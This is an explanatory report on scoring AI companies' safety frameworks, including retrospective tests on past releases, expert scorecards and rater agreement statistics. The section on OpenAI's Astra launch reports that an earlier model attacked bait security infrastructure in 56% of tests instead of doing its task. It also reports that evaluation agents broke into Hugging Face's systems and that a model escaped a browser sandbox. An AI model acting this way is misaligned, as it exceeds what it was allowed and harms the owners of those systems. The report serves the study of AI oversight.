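# Testing AI safety frameworks by applying them to past model releases

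## What is an AI safety framework, and what does it mean to test one on past releases?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish their own. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks.

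A company that publishes a safety framework is in effect predicting that following it will keep the risk from its models acceptable. Past releases can help check that prediction without waiting for a catastrophe, because companies have already released many models, some with bad results, and each release left documents behind. Retrospective scoring means applying a framework, or a rubric for judging frameworks, to a release that has already happened. Done well, it could show what the framework misses, whether the framework distinguishes worse launches from better ones, and whether independent raters reach the same verdict.

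### The parts of a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a typical framework as having four parts. In risk identification, the company works out how a model could lead to catastrophe: who would misuse it, for what, and which abilities the model would need. In risk assessment, the company tests whether a model has those abilities. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards for each level of ability and when the company will stop training or withhold release. Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what outsiders get to see.

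A capability threshold connects the testing to the safeguards. It is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest developers, explains that in practice there are usually two thresholds in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold," is reached when a model could make extreme harm possible if the company released it with no extra protection. The company then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which is whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure.

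Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also ask companies to first state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then show that the safeguards at each threshold keep the remaining risk below that level. In the twelve frameworks they read, thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Some frameworks lack part of the if-then rule. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

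### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and requires them during development as well for a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

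In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, with no human help. It is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new attack strategy against a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because of this doubt alone, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

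By 1 September, testing had confirmed what was earlier in doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine.

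With the "if" met, the "then" required OpenAI to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and placed security infrastructure nearby as bait, which they could attack instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company released Astra later that month as its first Critical model.

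The half of this rule that uses "many" is much more precise than the half that uses "sufficiently". People can disagree about how many systems count as "many", but the condition still describes something a model either can or cannot do. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low to count as sufficient, so an outsider reapplying the rule would have to choose that number.

The framework may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, and Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anyone testing a framework on past releases has to choose between the version in force at launch, which is the fair standard for the company's conduct, and the latest version, which shows whether the company would now do better.

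### System cards and risk reports

The evidence such a rule needs is mostly in system cards. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers have taken up such documentation unevenly, so for some past launches there is little to score. Cards can also change after the launch. For example, OpenAI added results to Astra's card on 22 September, according to the card's list of changes (OpenAI, 2026). The results came from updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anyone who scores the launch from today's card will read results that were not there on release day. An evidence freeze prevents this by limiting raters to documents that existed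 on the release date, but it works only if someone kept the original card.

Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, regardless of when the company releases models. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. While a system card describes one model and its tests, in a Risk Report Anthropic must bring together abilities, threats and safeguards, give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

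One requirement in the policy is a small retrospective test. When Anthropic starts using a new high-risk model internally between two reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what has come out since. Anthropic makes this assessment itself. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information essential to judging the risk, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

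The February rewrite also made the policy harder to apply to past models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions, Anthropic set out the safeguards that each level of ability required and committed to pause if it could not put them in place. Now the strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and the test is whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists of controls proved too rigid, and because a careful company pausing by itself could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It acknowledges the drawback that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

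### Why the wording now has legal weight

Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large frontier developers, which the law defines partly by the computing power used in training, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Among other things, the framework must have measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

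If California can fine a company only for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. Someone therefore has to check whether the company kept its promises and also judge whether they were worth keeping. Finding the right document can also take care, because Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific definitions in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

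### Three exercises that go by the same name

"Evaluating a safety framework" can mean grading its text, checking whether the company followed it, or running its decision rule again on an old model.

Grading a framework's text requires only the framework and a list of criteria. Most of the work behind published framework scorecards is this kind of grading, including the work by Stelling and colleagues, who warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. A high grade means that the company has written down good commitments.

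An adherence check compares a company's conduct at a particular launch with the framework in force on that date. Anthropic checked itself in 2024 and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its current policy provides for a third-party check roughly once a year, which covers procedure but not "substantive outcomes". A company could therefore pass the check by following a poor rule exactly. Alaga and colleagues' rubric separates adherence, which is whether the company will follow its framework, from effectiveness, which is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it.

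In a re-run, someone applies the decision rule to the evidence about a past model to determine whether the result is to release it, hold it, or add safeguards first. The company's decision at the time is not an input. One could apply OpenAI's Critical cyber rule to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI placed at the High level, or to a model from a company that had no framework. Under an evidence freeze, Sol's 56% on the bait test would have to be excluded, however informative it seems, because OpenAI designed that test later. OpenAI has done something similar for safeguards alone. After agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tested whether the protections on its public products would have stopped the agents, and it believes they would have.

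### What a test on past releases could answer

Testers can look for gaps, which are kinds of harm or failure that a framework would not have caught even if the company had followed it. To establish a gap, they have to show both that something went wrong and that the company had followed its framework. Without the second finding, the cause may be that the company didn't follow the framework. Companies can also object that the framework was never meant to cover the harm. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks are for risks that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and greater than those of existing tools, and OpenAI handles persuasion through other policies. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether those other policies caught the harm.

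Discriminative power is how well a score separates releases that went badly from those that did not. Measuring it requires releases of both kinds, because a rule that flags eight out of ten bad releases is uninformative if it also flags eight out of ten good ones. No full validation study of this kind yet exists for a safety framework.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree when they score the same thing. Alaga and colleagues expected problems with it in their own rubric, since many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. Poor agreement undermines the other results, because a gap that only one rater finds may reflect that rater's judgment. Even close agreement doesn't prove the scores are right, since all the raters can be wrong together.

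A company can follow its safety framework and still release a harmful model. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a framework with one rule: if a model correctly answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions about growing dangerous viruses, Larkfield must add filters and have outsiders try to get past them before release. Its new chat model scores 38%. Larkfield runs the test on time, publishes the score in the system card and releases the model. Within two months, Larkfield withdraws the model because it has been advising distressed users to stop taking their medication.

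An adherence check finds nothing wrong. Reliability is perfect, because any two people who re-run the rule will agree that 38 is less than 60. Yet the framework has a gap, since it doesn't cover how the model treats vulnerable users. If Larkfield's previous model scored 35% and caused no trouble, the rule also produced the same result for a good launch and a bad one, although two launches are far too few to measure discriminative power.

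Larkfield then adds a sentence promising not to release any model that poses an unacceptable risk to vulnerable users. This closes the gap on paper, but three raters applying the new rule to the original system card would disagree. One would hold the model back because the card reports no tests with distressed users, while the other two would release it because nothing in the card points to harm.

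## How have outside groups scored AI companies, and what did they measure?

Outside groups have scored AI companies since at least 2023, when Bommasani and colleagues graded major developers against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) believe this was the first such assessment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they checked what companies had disclosed about keeping their promises to the US government. A panel of experts grades companies' overall safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored only the text of safety frameworks.

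All three methods give a company one score for its practices, its policy or its promises, not a score for each release, so anyone who wants to grade a particular past release has to adapt them first.

| Scorecard | What it covers | Evidence | Scale and weights | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Safety practices of 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public documents, press reports, benchmarks and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Letter grades; experts choose weights within each of six domains, and the domains count equally | Mistral 0.33, Anthropic 2.66 (out of 4.3) |
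| Stelling and colleagues | Text of 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | The frameworks alone | 0% to 100% per criterion, fixed weights | Cohere 8%, Anthropic 34% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' actions on White House commitments, 30 indicators | Companies' own disclosures, up to 31 December 2024 | Yes or no, all indicators equal | Apple 13.3%, OpenAI 83.3% |

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, with a focus on AI. The institute says it published its first index in November 2024, two more in July and December 2025, and the fourth in July 2026. The 37 indicators in the latest edition fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems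 that match or exceed human abilities.

Staff at the Institute gathered the evidence and sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom publish, such as whistleblowing policies and the financial ties of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Staff added a summary of Chinese regulation to the evidence on the Chinese companies so that panel members would not judge them by American and European disclosure practices.

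Seven experts, six of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They had a description of each grade's standard but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one expert could treat outside testing as decisive while another gave more weight to bug bounties. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them across experts, and then averaged the six domains.

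Experts choose the weights, but the domains count equally, so the four indicators on existential safety matter as much to the total as the ten on information sharing. One of those ten is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. A company that declines loses credit on that indicator, along with the chance to supply evidence that might have raised its score on others. This happened to xAI, which failed to submit a survey for the first time since the first edition.

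Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) were nearly tied, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. For example, OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in the results table, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+, and the text beside the table still lists a C+. Grades were lowest in existential safety, where no company did better than a D+ and six got an F.

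The safety frameworks domain comes closest to measuring how good a company's release rules are. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but each got a D-, partly because they had signed general safety commitments and have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published and revised a framework, scored a third of a letter grade higher than they did. The experts complained that nothing in xAI's framework connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

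Unlike the other two scorecards, the Index includes some evidence of how models behave. Its current harms domain draws on safety benchmarks, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute added indicators for major incidents and military use. The Institute treats benchmark results as a floor and thinks the domain probably understates real harm. Combining this evidence with promises and disclosures gives a broader picture of a company but makes the overall score hard to interpret. A company with good policies and badly behaved models could get the same score as one with poor policies and well-behaved models.

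Readers also cannot trace a grade to its reasons. The Institute publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that seven experts agreed or that they split between A and F.

### Scoring the text of a framework

SaferAI's method scores each framework against 65 criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from a scheme by Campos and colleagues (2025). That scheme adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

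The scorers read only the frameworks. In an earlier round in 2024, SaferAI also counted system cards and research papers. It stopped because large companies publish more of these documents, and because the documents may describe something a company did once rather than a standing commitment like a framework.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, ahead of the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

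The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. They say that low scores may be natural for a young field. Their "peer ceiling" is more informative. It combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights, and comes to 54%, three times the median. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying commitments its competitors had already published.

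This gap varies by dimension. In governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Good governance practices exist, many of them familiar from banking and aviation, but few AI companies have adopted them. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a management-level risk committee, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. In risk analysis, the ceiling was only 39%, which suggests nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

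The ceiling shows what companies have been willing to write, which may be more than any one of them could carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

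### One criterion, from the text to the score

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires a framework to state clearly and explicitly the most risk the company is willing to accept, called its risk tolerance, for each area of risk. A company could do this in words, by describing a scenario it will not allow, or in figures, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons and a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks.

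Amazon's framework contains no such statement. It sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", defined as abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". A model reaches one of these thresholds if its instruction would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). Stelling and colleagues reasoned that Amazon had implied a limit by placing its thresholds where it did, but had not stated one. They gave the framework 25% on this criterion, the score for "partially addressed with limited information". They wrote that, to score higher, Amazon should state the maximum risk it accepts in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, separately from its capability thresholds.

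On the same criterion, Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% for tying its capability levels to an undefined "heightened risk of severe harm". The difference between Amazon's 25% and Google DeepMind's 10% seems to have little basis, since both companies only hint at a limit through their capability levels, although Google DeepMind also declined to set any acceptance criteria for misalignment.

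Amazon's 25% then passes through several layers of averaging:

- Two companion criteria ask for a tolerance that includes probabilities and for one that is entirely numerical. Amazon scored 0% on both, so the average of the three is 8%.
- These three make up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% is for the process of choosing one, where Amazon also scored 0%. That brings the result to 7%.
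- Setting a tolerance is worth 35% of the risk analysis dimension, and putting it into operation is worth 65%. Amazon scored 22% on the latter, which gives 16% for the dimension.
- The dimension is a quarter of the total, and Amazon's total is 18%.

The criterion carries about 2.3% of the overall score (the product of its weights, 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × ⅓). If the scorers had given Amazon 50% instead of 25% on this criterion, its total would have risen by only 0.6 points. One disputed judgement therefore changes a company's total very little, though a few in the same direction could reorder companies that are a point or two apart.

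The scores are not entirely independent, because one passage can count towards several criteria. The scorers used Amazon's threshold for weapons again when they judged whether its thresholds were clearly defined in words, and again when they judged whether they were defined in numbers. They gave it 25% each time. A vague sentence in an important place can therefore lower several of a company's scores.

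Stelling and colleagues published the quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, over 100,000 words in all, so anyone who disagrees with the scores can see exactly where. An outsider could not do this with a grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel.

### Checking promises with yes-or-no questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to reward outsiders who report flaws, to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

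Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording, and checked whether each company's own publications showed that it had done what each indicator described. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Apple four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether making the promises changed anything.

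Simple questions leave less room for judgement in scoring, but much of that judgement moves into designing the questions. All indicators count equally, so a commitment's weight depends on how many indicators its wording is split into. Public reporting has seven and rewards for reporting flaws have two. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

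The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company had done something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose this rule for consistency, and they acknowledge that the commitment's broad wording makes it doubtful whether it means much.

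Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The study gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The second figure cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no company satisfying more than two of the three indicators, the average cannot exceed 21%.

These zeros are also weak evidence of bad security. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without risking their security.

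### Two other scorecards, and how much they share

Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, scored companies on their efforts to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. It covered much more than frameworks, including safety research. This helps explain why it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University began in October 2023, measures how open companies are about their models. Its 100 indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, the model's abilities and risks, and its distribution and effects on society. In principle, a company could score well by disclosing everything about a dangerous model. Wang and colleagues based their yes-or-no method on the index.

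The scorecards also draw on one another. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but the institute's own panel assigned the grades. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's record of published research. A weakness that appears in two scorecards may therefore be less independently confirmed than it seems.

### A rubric that asks whether the framework would work

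The 2024 rubric by Alaga and colleagues sets graders a harder task than finding out what a document contains. It has seven criteria in three groups:

- **Effectiveness.** *Credibility* is how likely the framework, if followed, is to keep risk acceptable. *Robustness* is how well it allows for error, for example through safety margins and backup measures.
- **Adherence.** *Feasibility* is how hard the commitments are to meet. *Compliance* is how likely the company is to meet them. *Empowerment* is whether the staff responsible have the resources and independence they need.
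- **Assurance.** *Transparency* is whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them. *External scrutiny* is whether independent people review the framework and audit its use.

The grader has 21 indicators as a guide. To grade credibility, a grader would look for clear reasoning that links the company's threat scenarios, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, and then for experiments or case studies that support that reasoning. Expert agreement would get less weight because experts can share a bias. The grader gives each criterion a grade from A to F, including E. An A means that further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes, while a D means that major areas need improvement.

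Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. In their example, a framework that gets an A on five criteria and an F on credibility and robustness would be well run and open but useless. If an A is worth five points and an F none, a plain average still gives it 71%. They suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria instead, which would give this framework zero. Their sample formula also multiplies each group's score by a weight, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it changes every company's result by the same factor. Raising each group's score to a chosen power would weight the groups as intended.

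Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply their rubric. The one that needs the fewest resources is a survey, in which independent experts grade each criterion and give reasons. They prefer more than 20 participants and suggest reporting how much the answers vary as well as the average. The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts resembles a small survey, but the institute did not publish how much their grades varied.

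A Delphi study starts with the same survey. The participants then see the combined grades and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their answers. The organisers can repeat this until the group agrees. The discussion exposes participants to arguments they had missed, but a Delphi study takes much longer to arrange than a survey alone, and participants may be swayed by the most prominent expert instead of the best argument.

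In an audit, the graders get access to confidential documents and staff, and can watch safety tests. Audits take the most time and depend on the company's cooperation, but they are also the most promising way to grade compliance and empowerment, because a company can write in its framework that its safety staff are independent even if a product manager can overrule them. Alaga and colleagues demonstrated the rubric only on five invented frameworks.

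### What public documents can and cannot show

A company that does something privately can get the same score as one that does not do it at all. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means the framework does not mention the subject. For Wang and colleagues, a zero can mean they found no document or that the document was not convincing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

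Stelling and colleagues defend marking a company down for practices its framework doesn't mention. They chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so they take a low score to mean that the framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair standard for accountability, since the public cannot hold a company to a promise it never made, but a low score is a poor basis for concluding that the company's models are more dangerous than a competitor's.

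Stelling and colleagues say that they measure the presence of commitments, not their quality, so a company can score well for defining thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor without the necessary expertise. The fictional Larkfield would get credit for its 60% threshold even if the right number were 30%. SaferAI also scores companies on whether they justify their thresholds, but scorers who read only the framework have no data to check the justification against.

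Companies may also break the promises that earned them points. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

Text is much better evidence of what a company has promised and when, so it is well suited to comparing one version of a framework with the next. Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's second version described a threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The third version mentioned only "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Both companies' scores fell. These changes may not match what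 happens inside the companies, but outsiders can establish from the text alone that the public commitments became weaker.

### Do public grades change what companies do?

The people who make these scorecards hope to improve companies' practices as well as describe them. Alaga and colleagues compare grading to peer review, which finds faults that authors can correct. They also expect companies to compete for good grades, leading to a "race to the top", and think regulators will need practice in judging frameworks before the law requires them to do it. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company makes a commitment, its competitors find it harder to call that commitment impractical.

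The scorecards have found gaps that companies could act on. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. The Future of Life Institute's panel noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people to cause harm.

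There is little evidence that companies act on these evaluations. Stelling and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, but judging by their titles, none is about AI companies. Three are about corporate reputation, recruitment or the shaming of corporate offenders. The fourth, presumably cited in error, is about contraceptive knowledge and use among adolescents in Nigeria.

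A study of an older index gives more direct evidence, though of a different effect. Wang and colleagues report that Kogen (2024) examined the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. Grades may therefore work by informing campaigners, even if companies don't respond to the grades directly.

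The AI Safety Index shows no general improvement. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, three kept the same letter grade, four fell, and only Meta rose, from D to D+, after publishing a more detailed framework. The comparison is imperfect because the Institute added two indicators on incidents and military use and one new panel member. Several companies published fuller frameworks during this period, but approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU gave them a reason to do so regardless of their grades.

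California's fines give companies an incentive to promise little, which grades could in principle offset. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, one of the Institute's experts judged that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade.

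## Would two raters give the same launch the same score?

No published study seems to have measured how closely independent raters agree when they score the same model launch against a safety framework. The nearest evidence comes from scorecards of whole companies, a few of which had two people score every item separately. Those people agreed moderately to fairly well on yes-or-no questions about what a company had published. In other fields, experts agreed much less when they had to judge how safe or how good something was. Scoring a launch involves both kinds of question.

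### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who answer yes or no at random will still agree about half the time, so a plain percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on everything and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If one rater says yes to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, then by chance they will both say yes to a share *ab* and both say no to a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Chance agreement is the sum of these two shares.

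In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, two of the researchers gave the same score on 363 of 480 items, or 75.6%. The paper does not report how often each rater scored yes, but 53.3% of the final scores were yes. If both raters scored yes at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51.

The kappa of 0.51 is an estimate, because the team settled the raters' 117 disagreements by discussion and the final total may match neither rater's. As long as the items they agreed on kept their scores, the true kappa is between 0.46 and 0.54, however the raters split on the 117. Wang and colleagues describe their agreement as "substantial", but on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which most such studies use, 0.51 is "moderate" and "substantial" applies only above 0.60.

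Disagreement on this scale could affect the ranking. The 117 items come to about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 points. The two raters' totals for an average company would have differed by about 24 points if one rater was always the more generous, and not at all if the disagreements ran evenly in both directions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished exactly one indicator apart, so the order of the top four may depend on how the team settled a few disputes.

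Percent agreement is even more misleading when nearly every answer is the same, which could easily happen with release decisions. Suppose two raters apply a release rule to 20 past launches, and each would have held back a different one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is slightly below zero.

Twenty launches is also a small sample. If two raters were as consistent on 20 launches as Wang and colleagues' scorers were on 480 items, the 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about 0.1 to 0.9.

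### Agreement in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford index also had two researchers score every item. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports both percentage agreement and kappa, so we can check the shortcut of estimating kappa from final scores. The shortcut gives 0.68, and the published figure is 0.67. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) report percentage agreement, from which kappa can be estimated in the same way.

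| Scorecard | Items | Raters agreed | Final scores of "yes" | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 37% | 0.68 |
| Transparency Index 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | 58% | 0.70 |
| Transparency Index 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | 41% | 0.78 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 75.6% | 53% | 0.51 |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the index and the White House study. Wang and colleagues attribute many of their disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. One of their indicators, for example, is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The index uses narrower questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. In 2023, its raters disagreed mainly because one had overlooked a document or they interpreted the details of an indicator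 differently.

The 2025 edition reduced both problems. For each company, the raters worked from a report covering all 100 indicators, and Wan and colleagues tightened many definitions. Earlier editions, for example, gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one, whereas the new edition requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. Agreement rose by four percentage points, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, so the comparison with earlier years is rough.

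High agreement did not make the scores correct. After the two raters had finished, the index team sent each company its results, and the companies' replies raised scores by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of this came from new disclosures, but some came from corrections and clarifications. (If kappa is estimated from the scores before these replies, it falls from 0.78 to about 0.75.)

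For six companies that had submitted no report, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources its human researchers had used. The agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Two raters working from the same file both lack any evidence it leaves out, so the results of a test on past launches with an evidence freeze depend heavily on who assembles the frozen documents.

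### Near misses on a longer scale

A release rule may have three possible results: release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it. If one rater says "release" and another says "hold", that is a worse disagreement than if the second had said "add safeguards", but ordinary kappa treats the two alike. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

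With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement. With quadratic weights, it counts four times as much.

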